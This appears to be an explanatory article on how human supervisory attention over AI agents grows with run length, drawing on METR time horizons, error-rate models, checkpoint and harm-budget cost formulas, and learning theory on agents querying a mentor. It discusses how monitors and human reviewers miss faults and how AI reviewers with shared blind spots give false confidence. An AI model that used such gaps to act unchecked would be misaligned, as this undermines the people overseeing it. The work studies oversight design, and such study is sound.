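# How Human Supervisory Attention Scales as AI Deployments Run Longer

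## What counts as supervisory attention and as a longer run

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions through tools, such as running code, editing files, searching the web or sending messages. Supervisory attention is the total time that the person responsible for an agent spends telling it what to do, permitting or refusing particular actions, watching it, answering its questions and checking the result. Agents mostly work for minutes at a time, but some now work for days, and it is unclear how much human time the longer assignments need.

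Suppose a programmer asks a coding agent to repair a failing test. The agent finishes in 45 seconds, the median for one turn of work in Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code according to jc-aiwiki, a third-party set of notes on the company's usage data. The programmer spends a minute reading the change. Now suppose the same agent is assigned to keep a company's data pipeline running for a week and repair whatever breaks. A week contains 13,440 stretches of 45 seconds. Reading for a minute after each would take 224 hours, but a week has only 168, so one person cannot supervise the long assignment the way the programmer supervised the short one. Does the human time needed still grow in proportion to the length of a run (one continuous stretch of work, from start to final stop), or does it grow more slowly because the agent settles in, or faster because mistakes accumulate?

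### Forms of attention and their units

Supervisory attention takes five forms. Steering happens before the run, when someone writes the instructions, sets the permissions and decides what a finished result looks like. It is most naturally measured in minutes.

Approval of single actions happens during the run, when the agent must wait for a person to allow its next command. Researchers usually measure it by the number of approvals or the share of actions that a person reviewed. Live monitoring means watching the agent as it works. It also takes time, but a log of the agent's actions doesn't record silent watching, so researchers often count interventions instead. These are human acts that change the course of a run, such as corrections or interruptions.

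Supervisory attention also includes answering queries, which are questions the agent asks because it cannot determine what to do. A fixed rule, by contrast, triggers an approval. The last kind of attention is checking finished work, including the time people spend repairing the faults they find.

Software can do part of the supervision. A monitor, often an AI model, reads the agent's actions and flags some of them. People spend time only when the monitor passes them a flagged action, which is called escalation. A company could therefore truthfully report that it reviews 100% of actions even if its staff read only one in a thousand.

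Different measures of supervision can move in opposite directions. According to jc-aiwiki's notes, use of automatic approval in Claude Code rises from 20% among new users to more than 40% among those with at least 750 sessions, which suggests that supervision falls with experience. But the interruption rate also rises, from 5% to about 9%, and by that measure supervision increases. Neither figure measures how many minutes users spend supervising. Experienced users probably stop approving every command and instead step in when they see something going wrong.

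Comparing the forms takes a common unit. Total attention over a run, in minutes, is

A = S + (n₁ × t₁) + W + (n₂ × t₂) + C

where S is steering time, n₁ the number of approvals and t₁ the minutes each one takes, W the time spent watching, n₂ the number of queries and t₂ the minutes per answer, and C the time spent checking. Dividing A by the length of the run gives the attention rate.

In the formula, a count of queries converts into minutes at a steady rate only if t₂ is constant, and on long runs it may not be. Someone who gets a question forty seconds into a task still has the task in mind, but after three days they may need to read for twenty minutes before they can answer the same question. The number of queries could then grow more slowly than the length of the run while the minutes spent on them grow as fast as the run does.

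### Three meanings of "longer"

The length of a run most obviously means clock time. It can also mean the number of steps, where a step is one action such as a command or a file edit. A third meaning is human working time, which is how long a person would have needed for the same task.

A run's clock time, its number of steps and the time a person would need for the same work can easily differ. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page of measurements from a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. An agent working five times as fast as a person would finish a forty-hour job in eight hours. If it also had to wait eight hours overnight for someone to answer a question during the job, the clock time would double but the number of steps would stay the same.

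The opposite case is an agent that guards a server for a week and checks the logs every ten minutes. Over the 168-hour run it makes 1,008 checks, each of which might take a person a minute. That is about 17 hours of human work, but METR would not call it a 17-hour task. METR treats 1,000 separate one-hour maths problems, for example, as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because many people could split the work. It reserves long task lengths for work like debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who knows what came before.

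The relevant measure of run length depends on the form of attention. Live monitoring grows with clock time, since someone has to be watching throughout the run. Approvals grow with the number of steps. Checking probably tracks human working time more closely than either, because a bigger piece of work has more to read. A claim that attention grows slowly "with the length of the run" is hard to assess without a unit for that length.

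### METR's task time horizon

The most widely cited measure of what agents can do, the task time horizon, uses the third meaning. A model's time horizon is how long humans take to do the tasks that the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure.

They assembled 170 tasks, from one second of human work to 30 hours. One of the easiest was to pick the shell script out of four file names; one of the hardest was to speed up a trading simulation by writing custom code for graphics processors, which takes a person about eight hours. Skilled professionals made more than 800 timed attempts, 2,529 hours in total, and for most tasks the length t is the geometric mean of the successful attempts. Each model then tried each task about eight times, and automatic scoring marked every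 attempt as a success or a failure. The last step was to fit a curve for each model:

p(success) = σ((log h − log t) × β), with σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

When t equals h, the bracket is zero and the predicted chance of success is one half, so h is the 50% horizon. The parameter β sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. GPT-2 (2019) had a horizon of two seconds, and OpenAI's o3 (2025) had a horizon of about 110 minutes. Over the whole period, the horizon doubled every 207 days, or roughly seven months.

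Growth has since sped up, and the measurements have become less reliable. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) put Claude Opus 4.5 at about five hours and Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, at about twelve (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 66 hours). Cotra, who works at METR, does not take the twelve-hour figure literally. Much of the problem is a shortage of long tasks. When METR (2026) enlarged its suite to 228 tasks in January, 31 were eight hours or longer, and it had timed humans on only five of those. Since May it has marked any value above 16 hours as unreliable. In June METR (2026) ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not put an upper bound on the model's abilities.

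The current values come from *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update with longer tasks published on November 20. According to the news site The Information, as relayed in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate, it rises tenfold in a year. The growth pattern matters largely because, if supervisory attention had to grow in proportion to the human working time of a task, the attention needed for the longest feasible task would also rise tenfold a year.

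The "working week" figure is uncertain because the human times in the new suite are mostly estimates. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that doubling times change by less than 10% under every variation of the analysis. But a systematic error in the human times, as large as the spread between individual people, would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a forty-hour horizon could be anywhere from 17 to 92 hours. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recomputed the horizons of 26 AI systems and found that tasks hardly get harder for AI between 2 and 30 minutes of human time. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller advance than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. The trend seems solid, but the latest value is accurate to within a factor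 of two or three at best.

According to METR's page, a model's time horizon measures the difficulty of a task, not how long an agent spends on it or can act on its own. A forty-hour horizon therefore does not mean that a model can work alone for forty hours. Anthropic made the same point about its own data in a text reprinted in The Greek Courier's *measuring ai agent autonomy in practice* (2026). At the time, METR's top figure was near five hours, while even the 99.9th percentile of Claude Code turns was about 42 minutes. METR's tests run in an idealized setting, without human interaction or real-world consequences, whereas in practice the agent pauses for feedback and users interrupt it.

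The horizon also doesn't show how much supervision a task needs. At a 50% success rate, half the attempts fail, and somebody has to find out which ones. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, and they could not confidently measure horizons for success rates such as 95%. If their curve held up to 99%, a fivefold gap at 80% would grow to about 200-fold, and the model with a forty-hour horizon would be 99% reliable only on tasks of about twelve minutes. This estimate extrapolates well beyond the data, and a rival description, the half-life model, instead assumes a constant chance of failure for each minute of task length. Still, the estimate gives some idea of how much shorter tasks may have to be before a model can do them unchecked.

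Automatic scoring also leaves out the supervisor's checking, because a benchmark run ends when the score comes in, before the supervisor has started reading the work. In METR's *Research Update* on this problem, Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks from two open-source projects and passed the maintainers' tests 38% of the time. METR's staff then read 15 of the results by hand and found none ready to use. Even those that passed every test needed an estimated 26 minutes of human repair, on tasks that had taken the original maintainers 1.3 hours on average. The 26-minute figure should not be applied to current systems, since it is a rough estimate from only four results and the model dates from early 2025, but automatic scoring of current systems still leaves out the checking.

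More recent figures from real work support this. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that in October 2026, agents at OpenAI completed 46% of delegated research tasks worth two to four human hours without anyone stepping in, and 35% of those worth four to eight. The rates in March were 23% and 13%, and they may have risen partly because researchers got better at choosing what to delegate. Even the October rates are far below what a horizon of a working week would suggest. Models' weak judgment seems to account for some of the gap. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new evaluations for its own researchers, its staff considered none of the designs useful.

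### What tends to grow along with length

Three other things often increase when runs get longer, and any of them can pass for an effect of length.

One is the number of systems running in parallel. OpenAI's researchers averaged 5.7 eight-hour agent workdays per day in October, or about 46 agent-hours per person, The Rundown AI reports, and more than two thirds of them averaged daily peaks of at least four agents at once. Those hours could come from four long runs or several hundred short ones. Osmani's *Agentic Autonomy Levels* sensibly gives the number of agents its own axis, from a single agent to an orchestrator that works through a backlog while people step in only when something fails. Where one person runs many agents, a fall in attention per agent-hour may mean that the agents need less supervision, or only that the person has less time for each.

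Autonomy, the range of things an agent may do without asking, depends on its permissions. An agent has more autonomy in a 45-second request with automatic approval than in a week-long run where it must get approval for every command. Permissions can also lag behind ability. Anthropic found that existing models can handle more autonomy than they exercise in practice, which it calls a "deployment overhang."

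The harm an error could do is even less tied to the length of a run. A single command can delete a customer database, while a week of searching the literature may risk only lost time. In one case that Anthropic describes and The Rundown AI retells, Claude diagnosed a broken pipeline, repaired it and tested the repair, then asked an engineer whether to deploy the fix. The human decision came at the step that would affect others, regardless of how many steps the agent had already taken. But longer assignments tend to come with wider access, so in practice potential harm rises with length. A study that compares short, harmless runs with long, risky ones therefore cannot show whether supervisors were responding to the length or the risk.

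### Three growth patterns

With those factors held fixed, attention can grow in proportion to the run's length, more slowly (sublinearly), or faster. The comparison below uses T for the number of steps and assumes that the first 100 steps take one minute of attention in every case. The square root and the power of 1.5 are only examples of slower and faster growth.

| Pattern | Minutes of attention | 1,000 steps | 100,000 steps |
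|---|---|---|---|
| Sublinear | (T/100)^0.5 | 3.2 minutes | 32 minutes |
| Proportional | T/100 | 10 minutes | 1,000 minutes (about 17 hours) |
| Faster than proportional | (T/100)^1.5 | 32 minutes | 31,623 minutes (527 hours) |

At 1,000 steps a supervisor might not notice which row applies, since even the worst case takes no longer than a coffee break. At 100,000 steps one person would need half an hour, two working days, or about thirteen weeks of full-time work, depending on the row, and the longest time is a thousand times the shortest.

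Each pattern has a plausible mechanism. Attention grows in proportion to the run if a person reviews a fixed share of the actions, say one in fifty. It is sublinear if the agent learns from the answers it gets and asks fewer questions over time, so the attention rate falls towards zero. It grows faster than the run if later steps build on earlier ones, because anyone judging step 5,000 must first work through much of what led up to it.

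The attention rate can fall as runs get longer even when total attention grows linearly, so a falling rate alone doesn't establish sublinear growth. Suppose a supervisor spends ten minutes giving instructions at the start of a run and one minute per 100 steps after that. The rate is two minutes per 100 steps over a run of 1,000 steps and 1.01 over a run of 100,000. It will never drop below one, so doubling a run that is already long will still roughly double the total attention. Distinguishing this case from sublinear growth requires data from runs long enough that the opening instructions are a negligible share of the total.

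## Cost models of how often to check a running agent

How much attention a run needs depends on how often the agent makes mistakes, the cost of a mistake, and the cost of having a person check. Cost models use these quantities to set a schedule of checks. The simplest models assume a constant error rate, so a consequential mistake is as likely in the fortieth hour of a run as in the first.

### A constant error rate

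Suppose a job is a chain of small pieces, the agent has the same independent chance of getting each piece right, and a single failure ruins the whole job. An agent that gets through one hour of such work with probability 0.9 gets through two hours with probability 0.81 and ten hours with probability 0.35. In general,

p(success) = e^(−rL)

where r is the error rate per hour and L the length of the job in hours. Success falls to one half at the length H = 0.69/r, so the formula can also be written p = (1/2)^(L/H). The length at which the agent reaches some other success rate p is H × ln(p)/ln(0.5). That comes to 0.32H for 80% and 0.0145H for 99%, or about a seventieth of H.

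In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) argued that this formula roughly describes METR's results. On this reading, an agent's 50% time horizon is its half-life. The exponential curve fitted the data about as well as METR's logistic curve, with one adjustable parameter instead of two. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model at the time, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. The ratio is 0.25, while the half-life model predicts 0.32, a difference Ord considered within the noise. Under this model, an agent with a 50% chance of getting through Monday's work has a 25% chance of getting through both Monday's and Tuesday's.

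For a model with a forty-hour horizon, the half-life formula gives 99% reliability on tasks that take a person up to 35 minutes, compared with about twelve minutes if METR's curve holds that far out. An agent working five times as fast would finish a 35-minute task in seven minutes, so a supervisor who wanted to be 99% sure of each stretch of work would have to check it every seven minutes.

Human success rates don't follow the half-life pattern. METR's human testers succeeded on about 50% of tasks that took an hour and a half, and on more than 20% of tasks that took twelve hours. Twelve hours is eight half-lives, so the pattern would predict a success rate of 0.4% (Ord's text gives 6.25%, apparently by mistake). Perhaps people are better at correcting their own mistakes than agents are. But the human curve combines results from people of different ability, and Ord pointed out that this alone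 could produce the slower decline.

### Whether the error rate falls during a run

If agents became more reliable as a run went on, long runs would need less attention than the half-life model implies. Hamilton (2026) tested for this with a Weibull curve, a standard tool for studying how long patients or machine parts survive:

p(success) = e^(−(L/s)^k)

Here s sets the overall scale, and k determines how the error rate changes during the task. The rate is constant if k is 1, falls if k is below 1, and rises if k is above 1. Hamilton estimated that k is between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models and about 0.37 for humans. Ord accepted this result in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* and withdrew the constant-rate model.

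With k at 0.6, a run 100 times longer would contain only 16 times as many errors. But short tasks would be less reliable, because for a given horizon more of the failures would come near the start. A model with a forty-hour horizon would be 99% reliable only on tasks of two minutes or less.

The Weibull curve doesn't clearly fit better than METR's own. Hamilton compared the two curves on 14 models, and each fit better on seven. METR (2026) tried about a dozen ways of fitting the data and found that the Weibull and most of the logistic versions predicted results on held-out tasks about equally well. The curves diverge at very high success rates, where there is little data and where agents sometimes fail at very easy tasks. When METR recalculated Claude Opus 4.6's results as if it had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, the 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours, while the 50%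 horizon fell from twelve hours to nine. If some of those easy failures are random and unrelated to task length, splitting a run into shorter pieces won't remove them.

A more basic problem with reading a falling error rate off these curves is that METR compares success on short tasks with success on different, longer tasks, so it never observes an error rate changing during a task. Suppose half of all tasks are hard, with an error rate of 1 per hour, half are easy, with a rate of 0.1 per hour, and neither rate changes. The average starts at 0.55. After three hours the agent has failed nearly all the hard tasks, and the average over the tasks still going is 0.16. The overall success curve would look like that of an agent whose error rate falls.

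Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote to the 2025 paper. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that it holds quite generally. A fitted k of 0.6 shows only that the true k within tasks is at least 0.6, so the failure rate within a task could be constant or even rising. Tasks do seem to differ as much as this explanation requires. According to METR, GPT-5 solved about a third of the tasks close to its horizon every time and another third never. If it had a 50% chance of success on every attempt, six attempts at a task would all have the same result only about 3% of the time.

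Zhao also used repeated attempts at the same task to test whether the error rate rises or falls during a task. If the rate is constant, succeeding twice at a task is as likely as succeeding once at an equally tricky task twice as long. If the rate falls, two fresh starts are riskier than one long stretch, so succeeding twice is as hard as completing a single task more than twice as long. If the rate rises, the equivalent task is less than twice as long.

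In METR's two public sets of run records, which contain 41,629 and 24,008 runs, Zhao found no model whose results showed a falling rate. In the older set, comparing runs launched at different times pointed to a rising rate for all five of the strongest models. The evidence from the newer set is less clear, since the same comparison showed a rise for three of the five models it could cover, but a broader comparison showed no rise for any of ten models when Zhao kept only tasks on which METR had timed people. Even a real rise might occur because longer tasks are disproportionately hard for AI, not because mistakes pile up during the work. To find out, researchers would have to cut the same task off at several lengths.

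The main evidence for a falling error rate no longer holds, and the evidence for a rising one is fragile, so a constant rate is still the sensible starting assumption.

### The best interval between checks

A checkpoint is a planned point where work stops or is saved so a person can review it. Frequent checkpoints take up the reviewer's time, but without them the agent can build on a mistake for hours. Let c be the cost of one check, r the error rate per hour of operation, w the value of an hour of lost work, and t the number of hours between checks.

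Checks cost c/t per hour of operation. The chance of an error between two checks is about r × t. On average it happens halfway through, so t/2 hours of work have to be thrown away, worth w × t/2. Multiplying these gives an expected loss of r·w·t²/2 per interval. Dividing by t converts that to a loss per hour, and so

cost per hour = c/t + r·w·t/2

The first term falls as t grows and the second rises. Their sum is lowest where they are equal, at

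t = √(2c/(r·w))

Engineers have long used the same square-root rule to decide how often a long computation should save its state.

Suppose a check takes ten minutes of a reviewer's time and costs $10, the agent makes an error every four hours on average (r = 0.25), and an hour of lost work is worth $20. The best interval between checks is √(20/5) = 2 hours. A forty-hour run then needs 20 checks, or 200 minutes of attention, and checks and lost work each cost $5 per hour of the run.

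The formula assumes r × t is small, but here it is 0.5. An exact calculation puts the best interval near 2.4 hours, though checking every two hours raises the total cost by less than 2%. By the formula, checking twice or half as often as is ideal raises the total cost by a quarter. The schedule therefore doesn't need to be precise, which is useful because nobody knows an agent's error rate exactly. Even the 2.3-fold error in time horizons that ErnestScribbler considered would change the best interval by a factor of only 1.5.

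The attention an agent needs grows in proportion to the length of its run. The best interval between checks stays at two hours however long the run lasts, so 400 hours of operation take 2,000 minutes of checking. A more reliable agent needs less attention per hour, but the rate falls only with the square root of the error rate. If the error rate falls to a quarter, the best interval doubles to four hours and the number of checks only halves.

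Something similar happens from one generation of models to the next. Suppose time horizons rise tenfold in a year and error rates fall tenfold with them. Attention per hour of operation then falls by a factor of 3.2. If people respond by assigning runs ten times as long, attention per run rises by a factor of 3.2. Attention per run would therefore grow with the square root of run length across generations, even though for any one agent it grows in proportion to run length. Someone who compared last year's short runs with this year's long ones could easily mistake this for evidence that agents become more reliable during a run.

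A mixture of hard and easy tasks also changes the schedule. In the earlier example, the average error rate fell from 0.55 per hour at the start to 0.16 after three clean hours. With the same costs, the supervisor should start with checks about 80 minutes apart and widen the gap to two and a half hours by that point. The gap never needs to exceed 3.2 hours, because even the easy tasks have an error rate of 0.1 per hour. Attention per hour therefore drops and then levels off, so over a long run total attention is again proportional to the run's length. Total attention grows sublinearly only if the error rate keeps falling within the task. If k really were 0.6, the best gaps would keep widening and total attention would grow as T^0.8, so a run 100 times longer would need about 40 times the attention.

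This assumes the reviewer finds every fault. A reviewer who catches only a share d of the faults at each check leaves the rest to spoil work until a later check, and the best interval becomes √(c/(r·w·(1/d − 1/2))). For a reviewer who catches half, the best interval drops from 2 hours to about 70 minutes, and the forty-hour run takes almost 6 hours of attention rather than 3 hours and 20 minutes. The formula also treats d as constant, although people tend to catch fewer faults the longer they watch.

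### When checking means reading

A check that always takes ten minutes is plausible if the reviewer only has to look at a dashboard. Usually a check takes some fixed time, for tasks such as remembering what the job was, plus time that depends on how much the agent has produced. Suppose each check takes ten minutes plus three minutes of reading for every hour of new work.

The total reading is the same however the checks are spaced, so the best interval is still two hours. But the forty-hour run now takes 320 minutes of attention instead of 200. If the error rate were 100 times lower, two checks would be enough and the fixed part would shrink to 20 minutes, but the reading would still take 120. So as long as someone reads everything, attention can't fall below three minutes per hour, however much the agent improves. Reading only a sample would lower that minimum, but the reader would miss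 some faults.

The worst case is work that makes sense only as a whole, because each check means reviewing everything done so far. If this takes one minute per hour of accumulated work, a check at hour 10 costs $10 and a check at hour 40 costs $40. The square-root formula then gives a gap between checks of two hours around hour 10 and four hours around hour 40. Checks become rarer, but each takes longer, and total attention grows as T^1.5.

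| What each check involves | 40-hour run | 160-hour run | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten minutes, whatever the output | 200 minutes | 800 minutes | Proportional |
| Ten minutes, plus three per hour of new work | 320 minutes | 1,280 minutes | Proportional |
| One minute per hour of all work so far | 267 minutes | 2,133 minutes | Faster than proportional |

An agent that guards a server probably belongs in the first or second row, since old logs have little bearing on new ones. An agent writing a large piece of software is closer to the third, unless the parts are separate enough for a reviewer to approve each one and not return to it.

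### A fixed harm budget

The checkpoint formula measures a mistake by the hours of work lost, which makes sense if someone can throw the bad work away and start again from the last good state. If the agent might send confidential files to a customer, someone has to review the action before it happens, because a check two hours later would be too late. The supervisor may then care more about keeping the expected number of harmful actions below some limit than about reducing the average time lost.

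Suppose each step has a probability q of causing harm, and a reviewer who examines a step beforehand stops a harmful one with probability d. Over T steps, of which the reviewer examines n, the expected number of harms is q × (T − d × n). To keep it within a budget D for the whole run, the reviewer must examine at least

n = (T − D/q)/d

steps. Take q = 0.0001, d = 0.9 and D = 0.01, which allows roughly a 1% chance of one harmful action during the run.

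| Steps in the run | Steps to review | Share reviewed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 0% |
| 200 | 111 | 56% |
| 500 | 444 | 89% |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 100% |
| More than 1,000 | No amount suffices | – |

The first 100 steps use up the whole harm budget if none are reviewed. Each additional step then requires 1.11 more reviews, because the reviewer misses one harmful step in ten. The number of reviews therefore grows faster than the number of steps until, at 1,000 steps, the reviewer is checking every step and the missed harms fill the budget. The server-guarding agent, which checks its logs 1,008 times in a week, would slightly exceed that limit.

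The limit on run length is D/(q × (1 − d)). Making the agent ten times safer raises the limit to 10,000 steps. Adding a second reviewer has the same effect by raising the share caught (d) to 99%, provided the two reviewers miss different things. The safer agent is much better because it also raises the number of steps that need no review from 100 to 1,000, while the second reviewer adds to the amount of reading.

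Knowing which steps are risky also reduces the number of reviews needed. Suppose that in a 500-step run, ten steps such as deletions and payments carry 90% of the total risk. Reviewing only those ten lowers the expected harm from 0.05 to 0.0095, which is within the budget and would otherwise take 444 reviews. Targeted review saves a lot of attention on runs of moderate length, but it doesn't raise the 1,000-step limit, which depends on what reviewers miss even when they check every step.

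Attention grows steeply because the harm budget is fixed for each run. If the supervisor instead allows a certain amount of expected harm per 1,000 steps, the share of steps to review is the same at every length, and total attention grows in proportion to the length of the run. A budget per run is also somewhat arbitrary, since an operator could split one long run into ten and receive ten budgets without making anyone safer. A yearly budget for each system would avoid this. But some harms call for a fixed total. If an error could destroy the company, the owners want the chance of it ever happening to be small, so a constant risk per hour is not enough.

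The calculation also treats harmful steps as independent, with the same q throughout. An agent that has misunderstood its instructions may take fifty harmful steps in a row. A reviewer who notices the first can stop the rest, so a moderate amount of spot-checking would prevent more harm than the formula implies. It would prevent less than the formula implies if the reviewer can't recognise that kind of mistake, because he or she would then miss all fifty steps.

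### Where in a workflow the checks belong

So far, the cost of checks has determined their spacing. A supervisor may instead have a fixed number of checks, say three reviews of a report that an agent writes in ten stages. Luo and Ding (2026) worked out where to place them in *Nonuniformity Principle in Human-AI Coworking*.

In Luo and Ding's model, the person has a detailed idea of the finished product that the agent cannot see. The agent drifts from that idea as it works, and its expected error in each stage grows with the number of stages since the last review. A review cuts the errors in the work done so far by a fixed fraction and brings the agent back to the person's idea. Luo and Ding proved that if reviewing takes no effort, the gaps between reviews should be equal, give or take one stage. If later reviews take more effort because there is more to read, the gaps should never shrink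 as the work proceeds (the nonuniformity principle). If the effort rises steeply enough, all the reviews should come at the beginning, one after each of the first few stages.

In Luo and Ding's theorem, the gaps between reviews widen only because the amount to read grows. The theorem doesn't capture the intuition that early feedback is more valuable because it narrows down what the person wants. Luo and Ding assume that the agent drifts just as fast after the third review as after the first, so it learns nothing lasting from feedback. When the reading doesn't accumulate, as with the server-guarding agent, the same mathematics gives even spacing. Even when it does accumulate, the gain from widening the gaps may be modest. In the rereading example above, the total cost is about 6% lower than with the best even spacing.

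Luo and Ding ran two tests, each with ten stages and three reviews. In the first, an AI model wrote the related-work sections of 40 machine learning papers from their titles and abstracts. A second model, which could see the real section, stood in for the human reviewer. In the second, the agent built ten web pages, and the reviewer had a design document that the agent couldn't see. AI models also scored the results from 1 to 10.

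| Reviews after stages | Related work: quality | Related work: tokens read | Web pages: quality | Web pages: review cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.93 | 0 | 4.36 | 0 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 4.86 | 511 | 6.21 | 6 |
| 1, 3, 6 | 4.94 | 819 | 7.74 | 10 |
| 1, 4, 9 | 5.06 | 1,122 | 7.04 | 14 |
| 2, 5, 8 | 5.01 | 1,180 | 7.56 | 15 |
| 7, 8, 9 | 5.05 | 1,797 | 6.58 | 24 |

(A token is a word or part of a word. The review cost for web pages is simply the sum of the stage numbers.)

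The clearest result is that any review schedule does better than no review. A schedule with widening gaps came first in both tests, but in the first it beat the nearly even and late schedules by at most 0.05 points, well within the standard errors of 0.12 to 0.18. In the second, nearly even spacing beat the schedule with the widest gaps. The late schedule did badly on web pages. It also had the highest cost in both tests, but this was inevitable because both measures assign a higher cost to later reviews. The tests could hardly have contradicted the principle, since four of the five review schedules satisfy it, including 2, 5, 8, which Luo and Ding treat as the uniform alternative but which has gaps of 2, 3 and 3.

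The tests involved no human reviewers, so they don't show how many minutes a review takes or whether tired reviewers miss more. They do support the weaker advice to check early. In both tests, reviews after stages 1, 3 and 6 cost less than half as much as reviews after stages 7, 8 and 9, with about the same quality on related work and clearly better quality on web pages. For agents that act in the world, the risk of harm can justify a later check. If the dangerous step is the last one, such as deploying the finished code, one of the checks has to come just before it, however much there is to read by then.

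### Verification as a limit on automation

In the running example, the reviewer spends ten minutes checking for every two hours of agent work. If an hour of lost work cost $2,880 instead of $20, the best interval between checks would be ten minutes, and the reviewer would spend as long checking as the agent spends working. Cheaper computing wouldn't help, because the expense is the reviewer's time.

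Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, apply this reasoning to the whole economy. They compare the cost of automating a task, which falls exponentially as computing power and recorded knowledge accumulate, with the cost of verifying the result, which human time and slow feedback keep high. As the gap widens, agents can do more and more work that people can't afford to check. They call this the "Runaway Risk Zone" and expect long tasks in particular to fall into it. They point out that the first popular AI products, such as chat, images and short bursts of code, produced output that a user could judge in seconds.

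The idea fits the cost models well, but it assumes verification will stay expensive, and there are two good reasons to doubt that. First, in the checkpoint model a more reliable agent needs fewer checks, so spending on verification per hour of work falls even if reviewers' wages never do. However, this spending falls only with the square root of the error rate, and where someone has to read all the output, it can't fall below the cost of that reading.

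Second, software can do some of the verifying. A test suite or a proof checker takes no human time once it exists. Catalini and colleagues recommend investing in such tools, but they warn against using AI to check AI, because models with the same blind spots produce false confidence. Under the harm budget, adding a second reviewer who misses one harmful step in ten raises the limit from 1,000 steps to 10,000 if the two reviewers' misses are independent, but doesn't raise it at all if both miss the same steps. How far AI reviewers can replace people also depends on the work. In METR's November tests, according to Newsroom America, models were worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments, which a supervisor can't evaluate by running a test.

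Catalini and colleagues' argument is most convincing on incentives. They expect companies to deploy unverified systems because doing so is profitable, while other people bear part of the damage. Under the checkpoint formula, if an hour of faulty work costs $80 in total but the company bears only $20 of it, the company minimizes its own costs by checking every two hours. Checking every hour would minimize the total cost, so the agent gets half the attention it needs. One remedy they propose is liability law that makes companies pay for rare, severe harms. In the formula, this means raising w until the company's interval matches the one that is best for everyone.

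## Learning theory on asking for help when mistakes cannot be undone

The cost models take the agent's error rate as given. In them, a check repairs past work but doesn't make the agent better at later work. Supervisory attention could grow sublinearly if the agent learned from the answers it gets, and learning theory gives conditions under which this works. The hardest case is when some mistakes can't be undone, because the agent can't learn by trial and error.

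### A model with a mentor

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) models an agent that receives an input describing its current situation at each of T steps. The agent then either takes an action or queries a mentor, a supervisor who shows what he or she would do in that situation. The payoff at each step is the chance of getting through that step without a catastrophe, given that none has happened yet. The agent tries to maximise the product of these payoffs, which is its chance of getting through the whole run without a catastrophe.

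Small risks compound, as in the half-life model. An agent with a payoff of 0.999 at every step has a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 steps. The agent never sees the payoffs, just as a driver who overtakes on a blind bend and survives doesn't find out whether the risk was one in ten or one in a million. The agent learns only from the mentor's answers.

Regret is the mentor's chance of getting through the run minus the agent's. If those chances are 0.99 and 0.60, the regret is 0.39. Plaut and colleagues want regret to go to zero as runs get longer, and the number of queries to grow more slowly than the run's length, T. The usual standard in learning theory is weaker. Under it, a spam filter succeeds if it makes 1,000 mistakes in a million messages and 10,000 in a hundred million, because its error rate is falling. A falling error rate is not enough for a surgical robot, because a single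 mistake can do permanent harm.

To learn anything from an answer, the agent has to be able to apply it to other situations. Suppose a babysitter asks whether a child may walk to the park alone at four o'clock, and the parent says yes. The babysitter can reasonably assume that the same answer holds at ten past four, but not at nine in the evening. Plaut and colleagues call this assumption local generalization. If m(x) is the mentor's action for input x, and x′ is some other input, then

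|payoff of m(x) in situation x − payoff of m(x′) in situation x| ≤ L × distance between x and x′

where L is a constant. Borrowing an answer from a slightly different situation can therefore add only a little risk.

Whether this is true depends on how one describes the situation. In a later paper, Plaut and colleagues give the example of spots on an X-ray. A 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot normally carry similar risks of cancer. If the risk jumped at exactly 3 mm, a description by size alone would violate the assumption, and the agent would need a description that put the two spots far apart.

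### Why sublinear queries fail in general

Local generalization alone is not enough. Plaut and colleagues proved that for any algorithm with a sublinear number of queries, the worst-case regret goes to 1 as the run length T grows. In the worst case, the agent almost certainly makes an irreversible mistake during a run that the mentor would certainly have completed without one.

The proof uses an environment in which each answer is useful only in a tiny area. The input is a random number between 0 and 1, and there are two possible actions. The range is divided into f equal sections, and a separate coin toss determines which action is right in each one, so an answer in one section reveals nothing about the others. Both actions carry no risk at the border between two sections. The wrong action gets riskier towards the middle of a section, as steeply as local generalization allows, up to a maximum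 risk of L/(2f).

Plaut and colleagues set the number of sections to the square root of the product of T and the number of queries, which falls between two extremes. With few sections, the agent can ask once in each and then knows the right answer in all of them. With as many sections as steps, each section is so narrow that a wrong guess hardly matters. For L = 1, an agent that guessed wrong every time would still avoid catastrophe with probability 0.61.

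Suppose an agent may ask 10,000 questions in a run of a million steps. The formula gives 100,000 sections, and the agent asks no questions in at least 90,000 of them. It can only guess in those sections, so it acts wrongly about half the time, or on roughly 450,000 steps. With L = 1, each wrong action carries an average risk of one in 400,000. These risks add up to about 1.1, so the agent's chance of finishing the run without an irreversible mistake is e^(−1.1), or about a third. If the run grows to a billion steps and the questions to a million, the chance drops to about 2%. The agent would face the same problem even if it knew all the inputs in advance.

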